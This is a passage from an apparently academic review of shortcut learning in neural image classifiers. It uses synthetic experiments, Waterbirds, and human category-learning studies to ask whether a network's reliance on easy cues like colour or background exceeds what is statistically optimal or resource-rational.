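The most interesting part of Burgert and colleagues' study for the ecological claim compares fields. They used the same architecture and basic training method on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images, and again weakened one cue at a time. Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape. In most of the medical datasets, removing colour reduced performance more than weakening any other cue. Networks for aerial and satellite images were the most sensitive to losing texture.

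We would expect this pattern if cue use fits the training distribution. The architecture did not vary, so a built-in preference for one cue cannot explain why reliance on the cues differed. The researchers' explanation is also plausible, because colour matters in diagnosing skin lesions and tissue samples, and farmland and housing look like textures from above.

But they measured only how much networks rely on each cue, not how well each cue predicts the labels in each field. Their image statistics record how much texture or shape a treatment leaves in a picture, without reference to the labels. It would be circular to call colour a good cue in medical images because networks rely on it, and then to explain the reliance by the quality of the cue. Researchers could avoid this by training a classifier on colour alone in each field, much as BagNets test local cues on ImageNet. The test should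 also use data from several laboratories. Otherwise nobody could distinguish the colour of diseased tissue from the colour of one laboratory's dye, which would be a hospital marker like Zech's metal tokens.

No measurement is necessary for the chest X-rays, which were already grey. Colour had a coverage of zero, so converting them to greyscale made no difference.

The results for single classes agree with this but have the same gap. Of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88.0% depended more on local shape than on texture. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included corn, zebras, guacamole and stone walls, which one would expect to have distinctive surfaces. The goal probably matters as well. With texture reduced, a ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when choosing among 16 broad categories, but an average of only 62% on the 1,000 classes, which include many breeds of dog. The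 pictures also differed, because the 16-category set consisted mostly of pictures that were easy for a ResNet-50 to classify.

Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, come closer to measuring the environment. They smooth away fine detail in each picture and calculate how similar the result is to the original. Sketches score 0.999, because they have almost no texture to lose, and photographs of dogs score 0.699. A network modified to favour shape was 3.1 points more accurate than the standard version on the sketches and 26.5 points less accurate on the dogs.

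Their measure shows how much texture a dataset contains, not how well texture predicts the labels. A collection of pure textures scored 0.709, almost the same as the dogs, but the two networks performed about equally well on the textures. Texture is presumably the best cue in both collections, so the measure cannot explain why favouring shape did so much harm on the dogs and none on the textures.

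### When both cues are perfect

Artificial pictures avoid the problem because the experimenters decide how valid each cue is. Jarvers and Neumann used such pictures in *Teaching deep networks to see shape* (2024). In one version, horizontal rectangles are red or blue and vertical ones are green or magenta. In others, stripes replace colour, or the letters L and T replace the rectangles. Both cues always indicate the right class, so each has a validity and a coverage of 1.00.

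Four standard architectures, including ResNet-50 and two kinds of transformer, learned to use colour or stripes and ignored shape. When the researchers made all the rectangles grey, the networks' accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. When they swapped the colours between the classes, accuracy fell to nearly zero. In the training environment, shape would have worked just as well as colour, so validity cannot explain why all the networks came to rely on the same cue.

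The transformers that had not already trained on ImageNet could not learn the task from grey shapes at all, so they had no real alternative to using colour. But a small convolutional network learned the task almost perfectly from grey shapes, and still ignored shape whenever colour was available.

Jarvers and Neumann trace this to the way networks learn. Training adjusts the weights a little after each batch of pictures, using the average of the changes that the individual pictures call for. All red rectangles call for much the same change to a filter that responds weakly to red, so the changes add up and the filter soon specialises in red. A filter that responds to vertical edges receives less consistent corrections, because they also depend on the rectangle's colour and the shade of the background, and many of them cancel out. Colour therefore wins early in training, even though shape would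 have served equally well. (A related explanation, the number of pixels a cue occupies, belongs with the question of how easily networks can extract different cues.)

The researchers acknowledge that learning may work differently with natural photographs, where no cue is perfect. Telling a wide rectangle from a tall one is also much simpler than recognising a cat by its outline. In their simple setting, though, they could change which cue a network used. They built a convolutional network in which neighbouring positions compete, which reduces activity in uniform areas and increases it at distinctive places such as edges. After training on the coloured rectangles, it classified 86.5% of the grey ones correctly, and when colour and shape conflicted, it classified by shape in 68.6% of cases. The effect was weaker for the letters, where training on coloured ones led to 63.9% accuracy on grey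 ones. The training pictures and labels were the same as for the other small networks, so the difference in cue use came from the architecture.

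## Comparing reliance with the best possible use of the cues

A network that relies on a cue may simply be making good use of its data. If a shortcut is nothing more than a fit to the training distribution, the network should rely on it as much as a statistically optimal classifier would, and no more. To check this, one has to know what the optimal classifier would do, and for photographs of cats nobody does. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore generated artificial data for which they could calculate the answer. (Their first author also led the experiments on cropping and texture.)

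### Two features of known quality

Each example in these data belongs to one of two classes, y = +1 or y = −1, and has two hidden numbers, z_c for the core feature and z_s for the potential shortcut. Within a class, each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve's centre is +μ for the positive class and −μ for the negative one, so the best guess from a single feature is its sign. A feature's predictivity, ρ, is how often that guess is right:

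ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)) = Φ(μ),

where Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ. Such a feature always gives a verdict, so its coverage is 1.00 and its predictivity is the same as its validity.

Hermann and colleagues fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.90 and varied the shortcut's predictivity below that. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the centres are μ_c = 1.282 and μ_s = 1.036. Within each class, the two features are correlated at r = 0.6, so an example with an unusually high core value for its class tends to have an unusually high shortcut value.

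The optimal classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and goes by the sign of the sum. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method, gives the weights:

w_c = (μ_c − r μ_s) / (1 − r²) = (1.282 − 0.6 × 1.036) / 0.64 ≈ 1.03

w_s = (μ_s − r μ_c) / (1 − r²) = (1.036 − 0.6 × 1.282) / 0.64 ≈ 0.42

This classifier is right in 90.7% of cases, compared with 90.0% for the core feature alone, so some use of the shortcut is optimal in this environment.

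A cue's optimal weight depends on how it is related to the other cues as well as on its validity. If the shortcut's predictivity were about 0.78, its optimal weight would be zero, although it would still be right far more often than chance. Below 0.78 the weight becomes negative, because the shortcut is then most useful for detecting random variation that it shares with the core feature. Take-the-best ignores such dependencies and would always follow the core feature, but it would lose only 0.7 points by doing so when the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85.

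### Measuring the excess

To find out what a trained network relies on, the researchers tested it on 900 probes, a 30-by-30 grid of evenly spaced values of the two features. In half of the probes the features point to different classes. The score is

reliance = A_s − A_c,

where A_s and A_c measure how well the decisions match the sign of each feature. A is 1 if they always match and 0 if they match half of the time. Reliance is therefore −1 for a classifier that uses only the core feature and +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. Shortcut bias is the excess over the optimum:

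shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

(This has nothing to do with the bias in "bias and variance".) Applying these definitions to four simple rules, with a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, gives the following figures:

| Rule | Accuracy | Sides with the shortcut when the features conflict | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 90.0% | 0% | −1.00 |
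| Optimal weights | 90.7% | 16% | −0.67 |
| Equal weights | 90.2% | 40% | −0.19 |
| Shortcut only | 85.0% | 100% | +1.00 |

The rule with equal weights has a high shortcut bias (0.48), but it is only half a point less accurate than the best possible rule and slightly more accurate than a rule that ignores the shortcut. Overusing a shortcut may barely reduce accuracy on the training distribution, so training may do little to correct it. Training on MNLI leaves overlap rules in place for a similar reason.

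### Making a feature easier to extract

Networks do not receive the two hidden numbers directly. Hermann and colleagues turned each number into a list of 100 values by multiplying it by a random direction w and an amplification factor α, then added the two lists:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c.

(Each w here is a direction in the input, not an optimal weight.) Amplifying a feature is like repeating it many times in a picture or increasing its contrast. It adds no information, and an optimal classifier compensates by giving the amplified feature a proportionally smaller weight. Amplification does raise what the researchers call availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature. They can also change availability through nesting, which means passing a feature through several layers of a random network that the learner has to undo.

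When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they also relied too heavily on a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. The standard network had eight layers, and results for each setting were averaged over ten training runs. In one illustrated case, the bias was 0.53. If the network followed the two features whenever they agreed, then when they conflicted it followed the shortcut about 27 percentage points more often than the optimal classifier did. A positive bias does not mean that a network relies mainly on the shortcut. When the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, a bias of 0.53 would still leave the core feature with slightly more influence.

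Bias increased with depth when the researchers amplified the shortcut 64 times more than the core feature and kept the data the same. It was also larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear ones, which can only add up weighted inputs. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce the bias. As expected, networks also favoured the feature with fewer layers of nesting to undo.

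The amplification experiments are the cleanest evidence that networks' reliance exceeds the optimum. The researchers fitted the optimal classifier to the same 3,200 amplified examples that they gave the network, so the excess cannot be due to a lack of data or to information hidden from the network. In the nesting experiments, the optimal classifier received the hidden numbers directly, which makes the comparison less fair.

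### Circles, squares and birds

The researchers then drew the features as objects, with a circle for the shortcut and a square for the core feature. Each object's colour depended on its feature's value. When both features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as the circle got larger. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network overused the circle even if it was less predictive than the square. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which could be one reason networks use them so readily.

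For more natural pictures they used Waterbirds, a set of images other researchers had made by pasting water birds and land birds onto photographs of water or land. They kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell steeply where they conflicted. An optimal classifier would change much less. Suppose the background's predictivity is 0.95 and the two cues are independent within each class. When they conflict, the bird favours its class by 99 to 1 and the background favours the other by 19 to 1, so an optimal classifier would always follow the bird. Networks trained to label celebrity photographs as "attractive" were similarly oversensitive to smiling.

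However, this comparison assumes that a classifier can identify the bird perfectly. The ResNet-18 had to learn what water birds look like from 1,200 pictures, without pretraining. If it often cannot identify the bird with confidence, using the background is sensible, and part of the apparent excess reliance is justified. The experiments that altered the backgrounds have the same problem. Networks relied more on the bird when the researchers enlarged it, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred it or added noise. All of these changes make the background less available, but some also make it less informative to a network that recognizes backgrounds imperfectly. Starting from an ImageNet-trained network reduced the reliance on backgrounds but did not eliminate it.

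### When every cue is perfect

When several cues each predict the class perfectly, an optimal classifier could use any of them, so predictivity cannot explain which one a network relies on. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on pictures of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation always indicated the same class. They then tested the networks on objects that mixed the cues, such as one with the colour of the first class and the shape of the second.

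A fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer all relied overwhelmingly on colour. The ResNet also picked up size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, size took its place. Jarvers and Neumann found the same preference for colour over shape with their rectangles. On photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age were equally good cues, all three architectures relied most on ethnicity and least on age. None of the three cues fully explained the accuracy on faces, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

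Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to how simple a rule each cue allows. They trained ResNet-20s of different sizes to find the smallest that could learn each cue with under 1% error on the training set. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters (adjustable weights), size 4,600 and shape 17,600. For orientation, even 273,000 were not enough. This ranking matches the order of preference, though four cues are few to base a general law on.

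They also found that solutions based on simple cues occupy more of the space of possible weights. They changed the weights of a network that used shape by varying amounts, then retrained it on the ambiguous data. After small changes it went back to using shape, but after larger ones it used colour. Networks that used colour kept using it after much larger changes. A training run that starts from random weights is therefore more likely to end at colour, even though shape would have worked as well. Similarly, a network trained on faces may base its decisions on ethnicity when another cue in the data works equally well, so its reliance on ethnicity is not evidence that ethnicity was the better predictor.

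### Why training favours easy cues

Training reduces errors on some patterns sooner than on others. Theorists study this with the neural tangent kernel, a function that measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. One can break the kernel down into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number λ (its eigenvalue) that determines its speed. In a very wide network trained on squared error, the error on a pattern shrinks over time t as

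error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηλt),

where η is the size of the training steps. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, then by the time training has removed 99% of the error on the fast pattern, it has removed only 37% on the slow one.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show for linear networks that features shared by large groups of examples have large eigenvalues. If most water birds appear on water, those images form a large group, and the network first learns the features that distinguish it. On Waterbirds and on the celebrity photographs, they found that a ResNet-18's kernel favoured labels based on the shortcut over the true labels. But they had identified those shortcut labels from the network's predictions, so some agreement between the labels and the network was to be expected. On handwritten digits with a patch in the corner,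 where they knew the shortcut in advance, a larger patch made the shortcut more available.

Speed alone would not matter if slower features caught up by the end of training. Lim and colleagues show that shortcuts can keep more influence even then, if examples within a group vary enough. But this result describes the best linear fit to the training distribution, so it explains why using the shortcut can be optimal for such a network, not why networks rely on it more than is optimal.

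Hermann and colleagues used the same kernel to study the excess and found that linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature. Wide two-layer networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, are more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of α and μ. In the worked example, the shortcut would overtake the core feature once its amplification was about 1.24 times (1.282 / 1.036) that of the core feature. This figure is only a rough guide, because the derivation assumes very little variation within each class and replaces the ReLU kernel with an approximation.

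These theories treat the kernel as fixed, but real networks develop new features during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a two-layer network that does learn features. The correct label is the exclusive or (XOR) of two inputs, so it depends on whether they are equal or different. Neither input predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. A third input, the shortcut, matches the label in most cases. The optimal classifier ignores it because XOR is always right.

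The network learns the shortcut first. Early in training, its weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially, but the shortcut starts with an advantage that increases with the square root of the number of inputs, or roughly tenfold for 100 inputs. Soon the network classifies most examples correctly and with confidence. Such examples hardly change the weights any more, so little remains to drive the learning of XOR. Even when trained on enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, the network almost always follows the shortcut, including where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

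LaBonte and Muthukumar prove this only for a nearly perfect shortcut, whose exceptions become rarer as the number of inputs grows. When exceptions were more common, some units in their simulated networks later learned XOR, while others kept responding to the shortcut. *Complexity Matters* (2024) also reports that separate groups of units learn the two features, and that the weights on the shortcut stay high after long training if the correlation is strong. So with enough exceptions, a network can eventually learn the core feature, but it may still use the shortcut.

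Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, found that even a linear model relied too heavily on a shortcut. One input always equalled the label. Another, the shortcut, was ten times larger and matched the label's sign in 90% of cases. The other 298 inputs were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but it scored below 40% on new data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. Using only the first input would have given it 100% on both sets.

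They explain this in terms of margins. An example's margin is positive if the model classifies it correctly, and larger the more decisively it does so. When a model can classify all the training data correctly, the usual training method tends towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The shortcut is ten times larger than the core input, so it needs only a tenth of the weight for the same effect. About 100 training examples contradict the shortcut, and the model gets these right by memorising their noise, which doesn't help it classify new examples. On new examples, the model was right about 90% of the time where the shortcut worked and about 30% of the time where it failed.

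This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are unbiased. The results probably differ because Hermann's networks had 3,200 examples for 100 inputs and minimised squared error, whereas Puli's model had 1,000 examples for 300 inputs and minimised a loss that keeps rewarding larger margins. Puli and colleagues also tried losses that encourage equal margins on all examples, and these reduced shortcut use in several image and language tasks. Lim and colleagues point out that controlling margins does not fully solve the problem, because the shortcuts they studied keep their influence under squared error with or without margin control.

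Fabi and Hagendorff blame the experimenters when the data are not varied enough. But Puli's data contained a perfect core feature and about 100 exceptions to the shortcut, so the model had all the evidence it needed. Whether it relied on the shortcut depended on the choice of loss.

Even the number of examples in each training step, called the batch size, can affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was a shortcut. Smaller batches, which make each step less predictable, reduced the shortcut bias, while adding noise to the pictures increased it. Their mathematical model predicts the effect of batch size, but it relies on the assumption that the network contains one part for the core feature and another for the shortcut. The experimental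 result doesn't depend on that assumption. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that reliance simply mirrors the environment, because changing the batch size doesn't change the digits or their colours.

### Is ease of extraction a cost?

A defender of shortcuts can object that the optimal classifier is an unfair standard because it leaves out the computation needed to extract features. People have to do that computation, and psychologists often judge them instead by resource rationality, meaning whether a strategy makes the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. If some cues are harder for a network to extract, a resource-rational learner should favour the easier ones, and what Hermann and colleagues call bias may be an efficient use of computation.

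Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give this defence its most exact form. They treat learning as compression. To send someone the labels of N examples, one can first send a rule and then the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. Leaving out the part that no rule could save, the total is

total cost = L + N × D,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example due to its imperfect predictions. The cost of the rule is fixed, while the cost of the corrections grows with the data. The core feature becomes the better choice when

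N > (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core).

If the core rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves half a bit per example, it gives the shorter total description only when there are more than 20,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or larger than 5. The digit's colour was an easy shortcut. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to the shape of the digit. In another version, each image also had one of many watermarks in a column of pixels. The watermark and colour together predicted the label better than the digit did, but took many examples to learn. With more data, the networks in this version stopped relying on the digit, so adding data can also lead a network away from the core feature. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated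 at 0.976. The paper describes even memorisation as the rational solution when there are too few examples to justify a more structured rule.

Rules learned by language-model architectures show a similar trade-off. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies transformers trained on sequences such as draws of coloured balls from a fixed collection of urns. The networks could memorise the urns or estimate each urn's contents from the draws, which also works for new urns. A formula with three adjustable numbers, which weighs each strategy's errors against its complexity, predicted almost perfectly which strategy a network would follow at each stage of training. When there were many urns, networks at first estimated the contents from the draws, because memorising was more complex. Favouring simplicity can therefore lead networks away from shortcuts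 as well as towards them.

These studies make a good case that networks favor some rules over others in a predictable way. Whether this is efficient depends on which resource is saved and for which learner. Marty and colleagues estimate L from the extra errors a network makes while it is learning a feature, so a complex rule is by definition one that this network learns slowly. Their predictions could still have been wrong, because they measured L for each feature on separate data. But if a rule counts as complex merely because the network learns it slowly, every preference produced by training will look efficient. Amplification shows the problem. Multiplying a feature by 64 leaves its information unchanged, and linear discriminant analysis finds nearly the best weights from the same examples with very little computation. A network that overuses the amplified feature therefore saves neither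 data nor computation compared with this much simpler method.

The savings from relying on a simple cue also come at a different time for networks than for people. Someone who uses take-the-best saves effort with every decision because they look up fewer cues. A standard image classifier performs the same multiplications on every picture, whether its answer depends on the bird or on the water, so relying on the water makes no decision faster. The only saving is in training, which engineers do once, while the resulting errors recur for as long as anyone uses the network. The simpler rule would also save computation in use if engineers built a smaller network to exploit it, but the networks in these experiments were the same size whichever cue they relied on.

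In many cases, the network has already learned the core feature during training as well. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds and tested them with the ordinary backgrounds and with plain grey ones. The table gives each network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

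| Training pictures in which background and bird match | Ordinary backgrounds | Grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the backgrounds were removed, all three networks recognised the birds about equally well. The network that had never seen a mismatch between bird and background had still learned the features needed to tell the birds apart, but its last layer gave the background too much influence. Kirichenko and colleagues corrected this by retraining only that layer on a small set of pictures in which the background was uninformative. The network was already extracting the bird, so the difficulty of doing so cannot explain its errors.

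Pretraining on ImageNet had probably taught these networks to recognise birds, which gave them an advantage. But the researchers obtained similar results without pretraining, using pictures with an easy image in the top half and a harder one in the bottom half. When the easy half was right in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, the harder half's class could be read from the network's last features almost as well as if the easy half had not been there. The exception was when the easy half was right in every training picture and was also much easier than the other half, with handwritten digits above and photographs of cars and trucks below.

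The Waterbirds figures are weaker evidence of excess reliance on the background than of wasted knowledge. The networks still misread some birds, and in the second row the background was right in 95% of the training pictures. A classifier suited to those pictures would give the background some weight, and would do worse where bird and background conflict. The extra pictures used for retraining also provided information missing from the original data, by showing that backgrounds could stop being informative. However, *Complexity Matters* reports that in its own experiments, retraining the last layer on the original training data also improved robustness considerably if the researchers strongly penalised large weights. This suggests that the networks could have used the core feature better without new information.

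Networks do not always keep the core feature. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that the earlier parts of vision networks mostly encode the shortcut and that the later parts lose some of the core feature. *Freeze then Train* (2022) reports that ordinary training learns the core feature well only if that feature is much less noisy than the shortcut. Where the core feature is missing, or the data are too few to learn it, acquiring it would take more data or longer training, so the resource-rational defence has some force. The defence then has to be made for the engineers, since they are the ones who would save that effort.

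The defence fits better where a system can vary how much it computes for each problem. Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes time and computing power. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026) describes a model that chose between two ways of testing hypotheses and used systematic elimination more as the number of possible hypotheses grew. If such a model stopped at an easy cue instead of reasoning further, it would save effort on that problem, as a person does with take-the-best.

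## Comparing the network with people

Fabi and Hagendorff defend shortcuts partly by likening them to the simple rules that people use. This part of the defence works only if networks and people use similar cues for similar reasons. If people use few cues because their memory is limited, and a network uses few because its training rewarded nothing more, a justification for people's rules may not apply to the network's shortcuts.

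People sort the pictures of cats with elephant skin by shape, while standard ImageNet networks mostly sort them by texture. But people and networks have learned from very different experience. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) reduced that difference in *Feature blindness* by teaching both to sort objects that neither had seen before.

### Novel objects in five categories

Each picture contained 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background. The patches formed five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments gave the object its shape. Each of the five categories had its own shape and also a second cue, which differed between experiments:

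1. a single patch of a particular colour at a particular location;
2. the colour of one segment;
3. the average size of the patches;
4. the colour of the whole figure.

Twenty-five people took part in each task. They saw 300 training pictures for one second each, chose a category for each picture and learned whether they were right. After every 60 pictures they took a test without feedback. The network, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, trained on 2,000 of the new pictures until it classified over 99% of them correctly, so it had far more practice than the people.

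The researchers used four kinds of test pictures. They scored the first three kinds by the category the shape indicated and the last by the category the second cue indicated, so each way of using the cues produces a different pattern of scores.

| Test pictures | Learner uses shape | Learner uses the second cue | Learner uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues, as in training | high | high | high |
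| Shape from one category, second cue from another | high | low | medium |
| Shape only | high | low | high |
| Second cue only | low | high | high |

Malhotra and colleagues also calculated what an ideal learner without any prior preferences would do. This learner counts how often each feature value occurs in each category and estimates

P(value k | category) = (N_k + 1) / (N + K),

where N is the number of training pictures in the category, N_k is the number of those with value k, and K is the number of possible values. Suppose a learner has seen 60 pictures of one category, all of them red, and there are five possible colours. The estimate for red is 61/65 and the estimate for any other colour is 1/65. If shape is equally reliable, it provides equally strong evidence, so the ideal learner uses both cues and is torn when they conflict.

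### Ignoring the better cue

In the first version of each experiment, both cues were present and correct in every training picture. People learned the task, averaging 70 to 89% on test pictures with both cues. In the first three experiments, they relied on shape alone. On pictures with only the second cue, they scored 20 to 24%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The network favoured the second cue in all four experiments, although in the first three it also scored above chance on shape alone.

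In the second version, 20% of the training pictures had no coherent shape because their segments were placed at random. The second cue was still present and correct in every picture. Shape never pointed to the wrong category, so its validity was 1.00, like that of the second cue, but its coverage was 0.80. Someone who used shape perfectly and guessed among the five categories when it was missing would be right 0.80 + 0.20 / 5 = 84% of the time, compared with 100% for someone who used the second cue.

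People still relied on shape in the first three experiments, and they scored 18 to 24% on the second cue alone. The network moved almost entirely to the second cue, and in most experiments its score on shape alone fell close to chance.

The network's shift was much larger than the ideal learner's. With 48 pictures of each shape instead of 60, the evidence from shape falls from 61:1 to 49:1, so an ideal learner still uses both cues and leans only slightly towards the second. But the network lost nothing by dropping shape in this environment, whereas the rule people used gave them no answer for one picture in five.

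The results did not depend on the details of the set-up. Two other convolutional architectures and a network without pretraining behaved like the ResNet-50. People's reliance on shape also did not change when they saw the pictures for a tenth of a second, or for three seconds in a task with patch size.

### When there is no shape to use

Malhotra and colleagues tested whether people had missed the second cue because shape distracted them. They used pictures with no consistent shape, so the only useful cue was the one people had ignored. Ten people trained on each cue, this time with 500 pictures. They scored 98.67% when the cue was the colour of the whole figure and 52.40% when it was patch size. They scored 21.47% with the colour of one segment and 17.47% with the single patch, and neither score differs reliably from guessing. The network learned all four cues.

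The researchers then told new participants which feature to look for, showed them examples and gave them three seconds per picture and a larger bonus. They left out whole-figure colour, which people had already mastered. The results for the other three cues did not differ significantly from the earlier ones. With ten people per group, a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but people who could use the segment or the patch at all should have scored well above 20%.

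Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people fail to learn the segment cue because it is hard to remember. A person may have to remember five colours from each picture and compare them with the colours in earlier pictures from the same category, while a network has no comparable memory limit. Poor eyesight does not explain the failure. In a pilot study, people looked at a highlighted patch, waited through a blank screen and then clicked on the same position in another picture. Their median click was only a quarter of a patch's width from the right place.

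If the training pictures are the reference environment and a high score is the goal, the network was more ecologically rational than the people. It used the cue with the best coverage, while people kept to a familiar cue that worked less well. This is a problem for anyone who defends shortcuts by comparing them to human heuristics, because the network fitted its environment better by behaving differently from people. It also means that psychologists cannot assume that a human preference for one cue reflects the statistics of the task.

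### A lifetime's environment

One reply is that people should not be judged by how they respond to 300 strange pictures. Shape had been a good guide to what an object is for decades before they entered the experiment, and a person who stopped relying on it after a few minutes would do worse outside it. The preference for shape may well come from experience. Malhotra and colleagues consider this possibility and cite studies in which very young children acquired a shape bias after intensive teaching of new categories.

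The researchers answer that experience did not have the same lasting effect on the network as on people. They took a ResNet-50 trained on Geirhos's repainted version of ImageNet, which teaches a network to favour shape, and gave it the novel objects. It used shape more than the ordinary ResNet-50 did when both cues were equally good. When the second cue had better coverage, it switched to that cue, even with all 49 convolutional layers frozen so that only the last layer could learn. Long experience with shapes may explain how people came to prefer shape, but the network did not keep its preference as people do.

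This is a good argument against treating such networks as models of human vision. It is a weaker answer to the reply about rationality, because people may be right to keep a preference that networks lose. Freezing the layers also preserved only part of what the network had learned. To adapt a network to new categories, engineers replace its last layer, which determines how much each feature counts. The frozen layers could still extract shape, but the researchers had discarded the weights that made the network rely on it. Changing only the last layer likewise changed how much Kirichenko's Waterbirds networks relied on the background.

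The order of a network's experience can matter too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that networks rely less on a cue such as colour or texture if it was not highly reliable early in training. But a lifetime of experience with shape doesn't fully explain what people did, because in the last two experiments they had no shape to prefer and still could not learn the segment or the patch. A limit on memory better explains that failure.

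Children have had less time than adults to form preferences. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with a ResNet-18 on new categories defined by size, shape or surface pattern. The children and the network saw six pairs of objects, with labels for one, three or all six pairs. The table gives the scores for pairs arranged to make the relevant feature easy to isolate.

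| Category defined by | Children, one labelled pair | Network, one labelled pair | Children, six labelled pairs | Network, six labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% | 100% | 90% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 96% | 80% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 100% | 90% |

With one label, the children learned shape easily and struggled with size, while the network did the reverse. Much of this difference disappeared with six labels, but it returned when other features varied along with the relevant one. In that condition, with six labels, children scored 48% on size and the network scored 100%. Each of the children's scores came from only eight children on average. The network also went through the same few pairs 200 times, apparently without pretraining, so the study compares children who already know thousands of objects with a network trained only on those pairs. Still, the children already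 preferred shape by the time they started school.

### Learning the easy rule first

People and networks were more alike in how many cues they used. In Malhotra's fourth experiment, the second cue was the colour of the whole figure. Judging by individual scores, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour, although the group as a whole appeared to use both cues. When shape was missing from a fifth of the training pictures, 7 people relied on shape and 18 on colour. This shift towards the better cue could be chance, as there were only 25 people in each group. Nobody switched cues during the experiment. The network also concentrated on one cue, whereas the ideal learner used both.

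Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people accepted lower accuracy to reduce mental effort. This explanation cannot apply to the network, which does the same amount of computation whether it relies on one cue or several.

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, followed the learning process more closely. They asked 207 people to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad. The bugs had three features with two values each, making eight different bugs. One feature predicted the right category for six of them and the wrong category for the other two. As a cue, it had a coverage of 1.00 and a validity of 0.75. Anyone who also learned the two exceptions could reach 100% accuracy.

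For each person, the researchers trained a small network on the same 240 bugs in the same order. Some people saw rule-following bugs and exceptions mixed throughout. For others, the exceptions became either more frequent or less frequent as training went on. The table gives the share of learners whose answers in the final test best fitted each strategy.

| Exceptions during training | Rule and exceptions: people | Rule and exceptions: networks | Rule only: people | Rule only: networks |
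|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% | 30.2% | 39.7% |
| Increasingly frequent | 65.3% | 51.4% | 22.2% | 19.4% |
| Decreasingly frequent | 19.4% | 29.2% | 56.9% | 58.3% |

When the bugs were mixed, both people and networks at first did worse than chance on the exceptions, because they applied the rule to them. Some people and some networks never learned more than the rule. Reaction times are consistent with people having ignored the other two features at first. People answered exceptions about as fast as other bugs in the first two blocks, but took longer on exceptions from the third block on.

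The numbers match so well partly because Rubruck and colleagues chose the network's learning rate and internal noise, and a rate of random answers, to fit the people's accuracy. But they fitted one setting for everybody, and it also reproduced the effect of training order. However, making exceptions more frequent improved people's answers on rule-following bugs but slightly worsened the networks', apparently because the last bugs the networks saw influenced them too much.

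A second experiment, with 1,027 people, examined the effect of earlier experience. Half first learned a task that needed only one feature, and the other half learned one that needed two features together. When they moved on to the bugs with exceptions, the first group was more likely than the second to keep neglecting the exceptions. The researchers' networks behaved similarly, so earlier experience can make both people and networks overlook useful cues.

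Some networks also discover an overlooked cue late and suddenly, much as people do in a flash of insight. *Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* describes networks trained with a penalty on large values of the weights that control which inputs get through. Of those with a hidden layer, 18.2% abruptly switched to a colour cue after a delay, and their performance improved significantly.

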